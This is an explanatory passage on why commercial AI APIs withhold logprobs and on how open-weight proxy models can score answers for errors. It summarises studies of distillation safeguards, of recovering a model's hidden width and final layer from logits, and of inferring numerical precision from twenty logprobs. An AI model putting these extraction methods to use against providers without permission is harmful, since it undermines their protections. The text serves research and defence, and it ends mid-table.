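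In October, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. This figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Anthropic also measured how much its model's reasoning helps someone train a copy. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens.

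OpenAI reached a similar result in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that student models trained on exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries at coding and defensive security work. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

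These findings give providers a clear motive for hiding reasoning, but they are only indirect evidence about logprobs. Anthropic openly cites distillation for another API restriction, explaining on a help page that it is limiting changes to the conversation around Claude's recorded reasoning "to protect against distillation". It had less occasion to cite this motive for logprobs, which its API doesn't offer.

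OpenAI's choices also suggest that preventing distillation isn't its only motive. It launched its first reasoning models without logprobs in September 2024, long before the distillation campaigns it described in 2026. It still documents logprobs for several GPT-6 models when developers turn reasoning off. If OpenAI considered logprobs dangerous in themselves, it would probably have removed them there too. Perhaps it sees little risk in logprobs from its weaker models, or something about reasoning mode keeps it from offering them.

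The word "attack" is disputed. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US accusations in September and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* also describes distillation as standard industry practice, and the use of closed APIs for it as a long-standing grey area.

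### How outputs reveal a model's hidden width

At each position, a model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden width. The final layer multiplies this list by a fixed matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The hidden width is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens or more.

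Because the matrix is fixed, the logits can't vary independently. A toy model might have a width of one, a vocabulary of three tokens, and a matrix with entries 2, 1 and −1. A hidden value of 1 then gives logits of 2, 1 and −1, and a hidden value of 3 gives 6, 3 and −3. Every possible output lies on one line in three-dimensional space. With a width of two, the outputs would generally lie on a plane.

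In real models too, each output has one number per vocabulary token, but the outputs span only d dimensions, where d is the model's hidden width. Anyone who obtains enough complete outputs can find the hidden width by counting how many are linearly independent. Logprobs work as well as logits here because, at each position, they differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all tokens.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first checked this on open-weight models. For Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the number of independent directions grew with each new output until it leveled off at about 2,048. With OpenAI's permission, they then tested the company's commercial models. For under $20, they recovered the entire final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, apart from an unknown change of coordinates, and found that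 the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048.

They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it. They estimated that extracting the model's full final layer would cost under $2,000, but did not do so. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated the width at about 4,096 for under $1,000.

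A model's hidden width tends to rise with its total parameter count, which companies often keep secret. But Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond the final layer and no immediate practical use for that layer. They left open whether such methods threaten developers more than ordinary distillation does.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to prevent the extraction or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already restricted one risky combination of features in 2023, when it stopped customers from using logprobs together with the echo option, which returned the prompt. The 2024 method also relied on logit bias, which lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Having both features made extraction about ten times cheaper, but Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits using logit bias without logprobs. A provider could therefore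 block this method by removing logit bias and keeping logprobs, so this history doesn't explain why a provider would remove logprobs altogether.

They also warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might leak logits. That could be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have removed sampling controls from some recent models, although neither company has publicly said so.

### How twenty logprobs reveal numerical precision

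Logprobs can leak information even without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format behind a model's logits from a single API response. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and formats with fewer bits can represent fewer distinct values. Lower precision generally makes a model cheaper to run, so a competitor could learn something about a provider's engineering from the format.

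The method works because softmax shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. Suppose a very coarse format could store only multiples of 0.25, and an API returned logprobs of −0.56, −1.31 and −3.06. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but the gaps between them, 0.75 and 1.75, are, so a single shift would turn all three into multiples of 0.25. With 20 logprobs, such a fit is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Real formats space their values unevenly, so Zhang and colleagues searched for a shift that made every value representable.

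They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a 16-bit format. BF16 also limits how precisely a customer can measure surprise. Between 16 and 32, it can store values only in steps of 0.125, so rounding two logits in that range could change the odds between their tokens by up to about 13%. That change is too small to hide a doubtful date like the one in the bridge example, but it could move an answer across a strict threshold.

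### Hidden reasoning and simpler products

Providers that hide a model's reasoning have an obvious motive to withhold the logprobs for those tokens. A top-k list shows the likely candidates at each position, usually including the chosen token, so it would expose much of the reasoning. This motive doesn't apply to the visible answer, because the customer already has its text.

Logprobs for the visible answer might still reveal something about the hidden reasoning before it. Finlayson and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed hidden prompts from models' full output probabilities. Hidden reasoning, like a hidden prompt, comes before the visible answer in the model's context, so a similar method might recover parts of it. This is conjecture, and a list of 20 candidate tokens contains much less information than a full distribution.

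A provider might also worry that customers would misread the probabilities. When a model copies its answer from hidden reasoning, the answer's tokens can have high probabilities even if the reasoning wavered between answers. Documentation could explain this, so it seems a weak reason to remove the feature.

The cost of sending data better explains why APIs omit full distributions than why they omit logprobs altogether. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that most APIs omit full distributions because they are large and expensive to send, and perhaps also to deter abuse. At four bytes per number, the logprobs for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens take up 400 kilobytes at each position, or 200 megabytes for a 500-token answer. Logprobs for only 20 candidates at each position would take up a tiny fraction of that.

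The maintenance burden is harder to judge from outside. Logprobs have to work with structured output, streaming, reasoning modes and several kinds of server, and OpenAI's customers have reported failures in some of these combinations. A company might reasonably drop a feature that causes such problems if few customers use it, but providers don't publish usage figures. Google's wish for a simpler interface fits this explanation, and so does the removal of temperature settings from some OpenAI and Anthropic models.

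### The case for returning logprobs

When providers withhold logprobs, customers lose the one-token test for unannounced model changes and a cheap way to filter out unreliable answers. O'Shei similarly argues that customers pay for hidden reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

Finlayson and colleagues regard some of the leakage as useful. Each model's outputs normally fill a different slice of space, so the slice can serve as the model's signature. Customers could use it to check which model an API is serving, and changes in it can indicate what kind of update the provider has made. In tests on saved versions of open-weight models, the signatures matched outputs to the right version with high accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers could keep this access to maintain customers' trust. A provider that wants to protect its trade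 secrets may not be persuaded, since the same measurements reveal the model's hidden width.

Advocates of disclosure can also argue that withholding logprobs doesn't stop distillation, because the text is still available. The campaigns against Claude are evidence for this. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, March 2026) tested how much a provider can hinder a copier by altering the text itself.

Jiang used Qwen3 14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 7B as the student. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in coding and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang then trained a separate copy of the student on the original answers and on nine altered versions:

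- Paraphrases at three strengths
- Deliberately wrong answers to 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts
- Answers with the reasoning removed
- Answers cut off at 512 or 1,024 tokens

Each student then took tests in mathematics, coding and conversation, which gave 27 comparisons with the student trained on the original answers. In 26 of them, the student trained on altered answers got between 93% and 103% of the original student's score. Even when 30% of the answers were wrong, the mathematics score fell only from 67.8% to 66.6%. In the remaining comparison, removing the reasoning from the answers cut the mathematics score to 31.4%, though it did not reduce the coding score.

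The exception may exaggerate the value of reasoning. Jiang removed the reasoning after the teacher had finished, which shouldn't change its final answers, but the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6% when Jiang graded the stripped responses. The stripping probably lost or garbled many final answers, or the grader couldn't read them. If the stripping damaged answers, the student trained partly on those as well as on answers without reasoning. Anthropic's comparison of full and summarised reasoning found a much smaller gap, although it used different models and tasks, and a summary keeps some of the reasoning.

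The other 26 comparisons have a weakness too, because the results table doesn't give the student's score before training and so doesn't show how much it learned from the teacher. If Qwen2.5 7B already did well on these tests, there was little improvement for the altered training text to prevent. The teacher and student also came from the same model family, which may have made copying easier.

Jiang didn't test the effect of withholding logprobs. Every student model trained on text alone, so the experiment can't show how much faster a student would learn if it also saw the teacher's top 20 candidate tokens. A direct test would train one student on text and another on the same text plus logprobs, then compare how many examples each needs to reach the same score. Until someone publishes that comparison for a current commercial model, providers can reasonably suspect that logprobs help people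 copy their models, but they don't have the evidence to claim that withholding logprobs prevents copying.

Some defences change the teacher's sampling instead of its finished text. *Antidistillation Sampling* makes the teacher choose tokens that are less useful for training a student. A speaker in a talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, reports that it reduced a student's accuracy from 62% to about 45% while the teacher's stayed at 80%. A provider that used this method would have a stronger reason to hide logprobs, since the original probabilities could reveal what the altered sampling was meant to conceal. According to eSecurity Planet, the NSA, FBI and CISA recommend targeted changes to responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation, along with better detection and information sharing.

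Providers could also return the chosen token's logprob without any alternatives. That would be enough to compute every surprise score, but it would reveal little about the rest of the distribution to someone copying the model. It would also withhold the 20 values that Zhang and colleagues used to identify the number format. Providers would also have to remove the logit bias setting, because Carlini and colleagues showed that customers who have it can recover logits from even one logprob per position. Detectors such as HALT would lose some accuracy. Judging by customers' reports, OpenAI has already offered something close to this arrangement with GPT-5.2.

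## Scoring an API model's answer with an open-weight model

When an API withholds logprobs, the customer can still score the answer with teacher forcing, using an open-weight model as a proxy for the generator. The score measures how unlikely the answer is under the proxy model. This can differ a lot from how uncertain the generator was.

Proxy models did badly at scoring GPT-3's long biographies in 2023 and better at scoring short answers in 2026, but the 2026 experiment included no commercial models. Researchers have since used proxies to score the actions of commercial AI agents, and the scores ranged from useful to no better than chance.

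### From a finished answer to a score

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Rebuild the prompt. Put the system instructions, any documents and the question into the proxy's own chat format, which marks where each turn begins and ends.
2. Append the answer as the assistant's turn, exactly as the API returned it, including spaces and punctuation.
3. Convert the whole text into tokens with the proxy's tokeniser, and record which characters each token covers.
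4. Run the proxy once without letting it write. Its output at each position is a distribution over the next token, so the logprob of the answer's first token comes from the last position of the prompt.
5. Use the recorded character positions to add up the surprise of the tokens in each word, date or claim.
6. Combine these into one score, such as the mean or the maximum.
7. Choose a threshold using answers that people have already labelled right or wrong.

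Rebuilding the prompt is harder if the generator reasoned before answering, because the API hides that reasoning and the proxy has to score the conclusion without it. The proxy may then assign a very low probability to a correct figure that took a page of arithmetic to reach.

The combined score can give some words more weight than others. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes a method that concentrates on the most informative keywords. In a short factual answer, the only such keyword might be a name or date.

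The labelled answers should come from the same generator and kind of task as the answers to be checked. Suppose a team has 300 labelled answers, 30 of which are wrong, and its reviewers can check one answer in ten. The threshold is then the score that only 30 answers exceed. If 12 of those 30 are wrong, a flagged answer is four times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. A new proxy or API model needs a new threshold.

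The scoring code is worth testing because mistakes in it can produce plausible numbers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) sets out several checks. Identical calls should return the same logprobs, and the token logprobs should add up to the reported total. The logprob of the prompt and answer together should also equal the logprob of the prompt plus that of the answer given the prompt. This last check can fail if the tokeniser merges the end of the prompt with the start of the answer. The paper also requires fixed versions of the model, tokeniser and chat format, because an update to any of them can change the scores.

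### Why tokenisers change the average

Tokenisers split the same text differently, so one may keep "1932" whole while another breaks it into four digits. Suppose two proxies score the answer "The bridge opened in 1932". Both give the first four words probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.95, and the year 0.10. Proxy A treats the year as one token, while Proxy B splits it into digits with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.215, which multiply to 0.10.

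| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the answer | 5 | 8 |
| Total surprise | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| Mean surprise per token | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Maximum surprise of any token | 2.30 | 1.54 |
| Surprise per character (25 characters) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Surprise of the whole year | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Both proxies give the answer the same total surprise, yet a threshold of 0.5 on the mean per token would flag it with proxy A and pass it with proxy B. Per-character normalisation fixes this by dividing the total surprise by the number of characters, which is the same for every model. Summing the surprise of all the tokens in the year fixes the same problem for the maximum.

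In the original version of this example, the generator gave the year a probability of 0.30. A proxy that gives it 0.10 therefore overstates the generator's uncertainty, and no normalisation can correct this error.

Tokenisation can distort the mean surprise per token even when one proxy scores every answer. A rare surname might take six tokens, with the first unlikely and the other five almost certain once the first is known. Those five tokens lower the average, so a doubtful name can look safer because it is rare. Dividing by characters has a similar effect on long names. To find one doubtful fact, it is safer to add up the surprise within each word or claim and take the maximum.

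Entropy has no equally simple repair. One tokeniser's entropy might measure the spread over whole years, and another's the spread over single digits.

### GPT-3's biographies

In 2023, Manakul and colleagues tested proxy models on text from GPT-3. GPT-3 still returned some of its own logprobs, so they could compare its probabilities with the proxies' on the same text.

The 238 subjects came from WikiBio, a dataset built from Wikipedia biographies, and were sampled only from the longest fifth of its test articles to avoid very obscure people. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) wrote a passage about each one, averaging 185 tokens. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences, judging 516 accurate (27%), 631 partly false (33%) and 761 entirely false (40%). Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and they agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was accurate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement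 and 0 is chance).

Each passage's falsehood score was the average of its sentence labels, with 0 for accurate, 0.5 for partly false and 1 for entirely false. The main experiment used LLaMA 30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the proxy. The sampling methods, which need only text, compared each passage with 20 others that GPT-3 wrote from the same prompt.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for three sentence-level tasks and the Pearson correlation between each method's score and the human score for whole passages. The "entirely false" column excludes passages that were false from start to finish, which makes the task harder.

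| Method | False or partly false sentences | Entirely false sentences | Accurate sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.730 | 0.297 | 0.270 | – |
| **GPT-3's own probabilities** | | | | |
| Mean surprise | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| Mean entropy (top five tokens) | 0.807 | 0.371 | 0.521 | 0.555 |
| Maximum surprise | 0.875 | 0.359 | 0.505 | 0.578 |
| Maximum entropy (top five tokens) | 0.858 | 0.324 | 0.503 | 0.525 |
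| **LLaMA 30B as proxy** | | | | |
| Mean surprise | 0.754 | 0.303 | 0.413 | 0.217 |
| Mean entropy | 0.808 | 0.390 | 0.430 | 0.338 |
| Maximum surprise | 0.740 | 0.271 | 0.311 | −0.228 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.809 | 0.373 | 0.379 | 0.356 |
| **Sampling methods** | | | | |
| Sentence similarity (BERTScore) | 0.820 | 0.460 | 0.442 | 0.582 |
| Question answering | 0.843 | 0.401 | 0.481 | 0.611 |
| Rarest word across samples | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.585 | 0.647 |
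| Contradiction classifier | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
| Prompted language model | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.671 | 0.783 |

GPT-3's own probabilities were a reasonable guide to accuracy, but LLaMA's were much worse. The passage-level correlation between mean surprise and inaccuracy fell from 0.570 with GPT-3 to 0.217 with LLaMA. For maximum surprise, it fell from 0.578 to −0.228, so a check based on that score would have tended to flag the more accurate passages.

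Entropy worked better. LLaMA's mean entropy identified false sentences about as well as GPT-3's, and entirely false ones slightly better. The comparison favours LLaMA somewhat, because GPT-3's API returned only five candidate tokens per position. On whole passages, all five sampling methods had a higher correlation than any of the probability scores, including GPT-3's own.

Manakul and colleagues also tried smaller LLaMA models and six other open-weight models. The passage correlations were:

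| Proxy | Mean surprise | Mean entropy | Maximum surprise | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 0.22 | 0.34 | −0.23 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.13 | 0.29 | −0.35 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA 7B | −0.03 | 0.19 | −0.43 | 0.22 |
| OPT 30B | −0.32 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | −0.32 | 0.05 | −0.48 | 0.06 |
| OPT 13B | −0.33 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J 6B | −0.39 | −0.03 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
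| OPT 1.3B | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.46 | −0.10 |
| OPT 125M | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.39 | −0.18 |

Size alone didn't make a model a good proxy. OPT 30B did worse than LLaMA 7B on all four scores, and its entropy had almost no relation to accuracy.

The paper's explanation is that models have different writing habits, so LLaMA may give a common word a low probability because it would have phrased the sentence another way. The paper attributes entropy's better results to the extra information in a full probability distribution. Another likely reason is that entropy at a given position doesn't depend on which word GPT-3 chose there, so an unexpected phrase affects it less.

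Differences in style would explain correlations near zero better than negative ones. For a correlation to be negative, the accurate passages must have contained more words to which the proxy gave low probability. They may have had more specific names and dates, which a weak model can't predict, while the invented passages used stock phrases. The improvement from LLaMA 7B to 30B fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it.

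The dataset may also make the probability scores look more effective than they are. Friel and Sanyal (2023) noticed in *ChainPoll* that some of the accurate passages were Wikipedia pages that GPT-3 had memorised word for word. A model gives memorised text unusually high probability, so the scores may partly reflect memorisation rather than accuracy.

### Why the choice of proxy can seem unimportant

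Friel and Sanyal wanted to check answers from gpt-3.5-turbo, which returned no logprobs at the time, so they scored the answers with three other OpenAI models: text-curie-001, text-davinci-003 and davinci-002. These models weren't open-weight, but they served the same purpose. All three performed about equally well, even though text-curie-001 is smaller than the others.

The score was a variant of entropy for APIs that list only a few candidates. The usual shortcut rescales the listed probabilities to sum to one before computing entropy, which discards how much probability lies outside the list. Five candidates with a probability of 0.2 each give 1.61 nats, and so do five with 0.02 each. Friel and Sanyal instead computed −Σ rᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is a candidate's original probability and rᵢ is its rescaled one. This "pseudo-entropy" is 1.61 nats in the first case and 3.91 in the second. The answer's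 score was the highest pseudo-entropy at any position.

This scoring method barely beat guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.550. It scored 0.611 on TriviaQA, 0.552 on questions about Covid-19 with retrieved documents, 0.520 on general requests to an assistant, and 0.519 on DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage. ChainPoll, the paper's own method, averaged 0.781. It asks gpt-3.5-turbo several times whether the answer contains a hallucination and uses the share of "yes" replies as the score.

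This finding doesn't show that the choice of proxy is unimportant where proxies do work, because swapping one for another can't change much when they all score close to 0.5. The three proxies also came from the same company as the generator and may have shared its writing style. The WikiBio proxies came from other developers and differed widely.

Friel and Sanyal also explain why proxies had looked good on SummEval, an older benchmark of news summaries by 24 models, with human ratings of whether each summary is consistent with its article. The perplexity of a summary under text-curie-001 had a rank correlation of 0.458 with those ratings, slightly better than ChainPoll's 0.427. However, a few very weak models had written many of the inconsistent summaries, and some of their text was almost incoherent. Perplexity was mostly detecting garbled English, so the result is little evidence that it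 can detect fluent false statements from a modern API model.

### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, returned to the idea in March 2026 with newer models and much shorter answers. They compared two scores, both of which come from a single pass of the proxy over the question and the answer:

- Cross-model perplexity: e^(mean surprise), using the proxy's probabilities for the answer's tokens
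- Cross-model entropy: the proxy's mean entropy over the same positions

For proxy A in the bridge example, cross-model perplexity is e^0.55, or about 1.73.

The experiment used seven instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. Some pairs matched a small generator with a larger proxy, and others matched two models of similar size from different families. The four tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions), TriviaQA with a relevant passage in the prompt, TriviaQA without one, and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The generator could write at most 5 tokens on MMLU, 8 on TriviaQA and 256 on GSM8K.

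The table gives the mean AUROC over 14 or 15 pairs per task.

| Task | Generator's own entropy | Generator's own perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

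The clearest gain was on MMLU, where cross-model perplexity beat the generator's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. Scoring OLMo 7B's answers with Qwen 7B gave an AUROC of 0.896 and caught confident errors that OLMo's own probabilities could not reveal. OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.503.

An MMLU answer is a single option letter, so its perplexity is one divided by the probability that the proxy gives to that letter. Scoring the answer is therefore close to asking the proxy the same question and checking whether it agrees. When Gorbett and Jana did that, the AUROC was 0.756, compared with 0.749 for cross-model perplexity on the same pairs. On GSM8K, comparing the two models' final answers worked far better than perplexity, with an AUROC of 0.898 against 0.623. Solving the problem again takes much more computation than scoring a finished solution, but the improvement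 on GSM8K seems to justify it.

On TriviaQA, the generator's own scores were often better than the cross-model scores. Without a passage, the generator's entropy had the highest average of the four scores. With a passage, when Qwen 7B scored the answers of Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.772 for cross-model perplexity, 0.875 for cross-model entropy and 0.885 for Llama's own perplexity. The worst case was Mistral 7B with Qwen 7B as its proxy, where Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847 but cross-model perplexity fell to 0.421, which is worse than guessing. The two models were almost equally accurate on this task, and the paper suggests that they had similar gaps in their knowledge.

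The TriviaQA labels may be unreliable for questions asked with a passage. Llama 3 8B got only 43% of these questions right, compared with 67% without a passage. One possible cause is the eight-token limit, which could cut off an answer that began with an introductory phrase. If so, some answers were marked wrong because of their format, and a proxy could flag them without detecting anything false.

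Gorbett and Jana identify several conditions under which their scores fail:

- A proxy can penalise a correct answer for its wording. Cross-model entropy suffers less from this.
- The scores carry little information about a generator that is almost always wrong. Gemma 270M solved only 5% of the GSM8K problems, and cross-model perplexity averaged 0.515 on its answers.
- A proxy that lacks the relevant knowledge is a poor judge of open questions. On TriviaQA, cross-model perplexity worked better the further the proxy's accuracy exceeded the generator's. On MMLU, the size of that gap made no clear difference.

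The proxy was at least as accurate as the generator in every pair, and all the models were open-weight with at most 8 billion parameters. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the scores transfer to frontier API models, which will often be stronger than the proxy.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

Answer length probably explains much of the difference. A GPT-3 biography had about 185 tokens, most of which reflected a choice of wording, so differences in wording between LLaMA and GPT-3 could outweigh the few tokens that carried facts. An MMLU answer involves almost no choice of wording. The GSM8K result is consistent with this explanation, since solutions could be up to 256 tokens long and cross-model perplexity scored only 0.623.

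The proxies differed too. The 2023 proxies were base models, trained only to continue text, and many were much weaker than the GPT-3 version that wrote the biographies. In 2026, both models in each pair were instruction-tuned, so they had probably learned similar ways of answering. The proxy also usually had more factual knowledge than the generator. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

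Using a small open-weight model to check a frontier model's long answers is closer to the 2023 setup, although today's proxies are instruction-tuned. The 2026 results are more relevant if the answers are short or the customer scores only the names and dates in them.

### Scoring the actions of commercial agents

Two papers from October 2026 used frontier models as generators, though they scored the actions of AI agents, not factual answers. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) studied tool calls, the structured commands an agent might use to query a database or issue a refund. Its generators included two models from an unnamed closed frontier family. The main proxies were Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B.

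They read the proxy's logprobs only for the values in each call, such as the amount of a refund, and skipped the fixed syntax around them. A second score corrected for values that are likely whatever the user asked for. It subtracts the value's logprob without the user's request from its logprob with the request:

ln P(value | full prompt) − ln P(value | prompt without the request)

Suppose the currency "USD" has a probability of 0.90 with the request and 0.85 without it. The score is 0.06, so the request barely changes the probability. If the amount "250" has a probability of 0.60 with the request and 0.001 without it, the score is 6.4, which is strong evidence that the amount came from the request.

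Neither the plain logprob nor the corrected score was reliably better. On xLAM, a set of fairly easy tool calls, their AUROCs were 0.750 and 0.760, compared with 0.710 for the agent's stated confidence. On BFCL v3, the plain logprob's AUROC dropped to 0.549, while the corrected score's was 0.714. On NESTFUL, whose calls build on one another, the plain logprob did better, with 0.643 compared with 0.554 for the corrected score.

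The proxy beat repeated sampling by a wider margin. The two closed models produced the same call in 94% to 96% of repeats, so there was little disagreement to measure. Comparing five samples scored 0.57 to 0.62, while the proxy's logprobs scored 0.72 to 0.77. Shrinking the proxy from 32 to 14 billion parameters changed the AUROC of the plain logprob by less than 0.015 but lowered the corrected score by 0.04 to 0.05. The 14B model took about 0.12 to 0.16 seconds to score a typical call on one graphics card.

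On some tasks, a higher logprob meant that a call was more likely to be wrong. This happened when the natural-looking value was a default and the correct one was unusual. The relationship was similarly reversed for LLaMA's maximum surprise on the biographies. Zhao and colleagues therefore use labelled examples to decide whether a high logprob should count for or against a call, and they warn against applying that decision to another task. They also make no claim about cases that depend on a fact missing from the prompt, which include most questions answered from a model's memory.

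*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results on longer tasks. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open-weight MiniMax-M3. The proxy, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored each run's final action by its length-normalised probability. The average AUROC of this score for predicting whether the whole task had succeeded was 0.47 on software repairs, 0.61 on office workflows and 0.46 on a set of long tasks that required specialised skills. The plain product of the token probabilities gave 0.47, 0.62 and 0.51. None of the paper's eight variants, some of which used every step of the run, exceeded 0.62.

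The proxy nevertheless looked well calibrated on software repairs, with an average calibration error of only 0.10. Its scores clustered around 0.69, close to the agents' success rate of 73%. A detector that gave every run a score of 0.73 would have an even lower calibration error, but it couldn't distinguish successes from failures.

The ranking may be poor partly because the last action of a long run is weak evidence about the steps before it. Missing context probably hurts too, since the prompts that King and colleagues rebuilt for many closed models lacked the hidden reasoning. They did not use the proxy for two other agent systems, Codex and Claude Code, because it needs the exact context of every step, which outsiders may be unable to reconstruct.

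## Borrowing an open-weight model's confidence in its own answer

A proxy model can also help without reading the API model's answer. The customer asks the proxy the same question, records how confident the proxy is in its own answer, and uses that number as the confidence score for the API model's answer, even if the two answers differ. Teacher-forced scoring instead uses the probability that the proxy assigns to the API model's words.

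The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose the generator answers B to a multiple-choice question, while the proxy assigns a probability of 0.90 to C and 0.05 to B. Teacher-forced scoring gives the generator's answer a score of 0.05, which suggests an error. Borrowed confidence gives it 0.90, the proxy's probability for C. When the models disagree like this, borrowed confidence can help only if questions that are easy for one model are usually easy for the other.

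In 2023, this method worked moderately well on multiple-choice questions, especially when combined with the confidence the generator stated in words. No published study seems to have repeated it exactly with current frontier models. Related experiments suggest that the method works less well as generators become more capable relative to the open-weight proxy, and that training the proxy on graded answers works much better.

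### The 2023 experiment

In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) paired answers from GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3, neither of which returned logprobs at the time, with confidence scores from Llama 2 70B. Each score was the probability of the option Llama itself chose. They used up to 250 questions from each of twelve multiple-choice datasets: eight MMLU subjects, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA and MedQA (medical exam questions).

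The baseline was stated confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that the generator writes alongside its answer when prompted. Shrivastava and colleagues tried 24 prompts for eliciting this number and found little difference between them.

Their main measure, AUC, is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which differs from AUROC. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, starting with those it is most confident about. AUC is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. Suppose a model gets three of four questions right. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, accuracy is 100%, 100%, 100% and 75% as coverage grows, an average of 94%. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the average is 48%.

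Unlike AUROC, AUC also rises with the generator's accuracy. GPT-4 got 73.5% of the questions right on average, so random confidence scores would give an AUC of 73.5%. At that accuracy, a perfect ranking would give about 95%. The results for GPT-4, averaged over the twelve datasets, were:

| Source of confidence | AUC | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.65 | 0.16 |
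| Llama 2 70B alone | 82.1% | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence, with Llama breaking ties | 83.0% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Mixture of stated confidence and Llama | 83.4% | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Stated confidence from repeated sampling | 82.8% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Mixture of repeated sampling and Llama | 84.6% | 0.74 | 0.16 |

Llama's confidence alone improved AUC on nine of the twelve datasets, but average AUROC barely changed. The two measures can differ because AUC gives more weight to errors among the answers ranked most confident, which lower accuracy at every level of coverage. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.65 on conceptual physics, but it fell on other datasets, offsetting the gain. It dropped from 0.67 to below 0.55 on TruthfulQA and from 0.72 to 0.62 on business ethics. TruthfulQA is hard for this method because both models may have learned the same misconception.

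Claude-v1.3 gained more. Its AUC rose from 73.5% with stated confidence to 76.3% with Llama's confidence and 77.2% with the mixture. Its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.67 and 0.69, respectively.

Llama's confidence was also a poor estimate of GPT-4's chance of being right. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.04 to 0.37 on OpenbookQA. GPT-4 got 94% of the questions right, so nearly all of the error must have come from Llama's confidence being too low. A customer could use these scores to decide which answers to check first, but a score of 0.6 wouldn't mean a 60% chance of being right.

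### Mixing and breaking ties

The mixture is a weighted average of the two confidences:

C = (1 − α) × C_generator + α × C_proxy

Here α is the weight on the proxy. The best values were 0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for Claude-v1.3. Shrivastava and colleagues seem to have chosen these weights using the same questions they reported results on, so the mixture's scores may be slightly too high.

A tiny weight gave most of the benefit. GPT-4 stated only eight different confidence values across all twelve datasets, and it stated 0.9 for half of the questions. Llama's probabilities took 1,456 different values, so they could rank answers that GPT-4 had left tied. The first two answers below both have a stated confidence of 0.9:

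| Answer | Stated confidence | Proxy's confidence | Mixture, α = 0.001 | Mixture, α = 0.4 |
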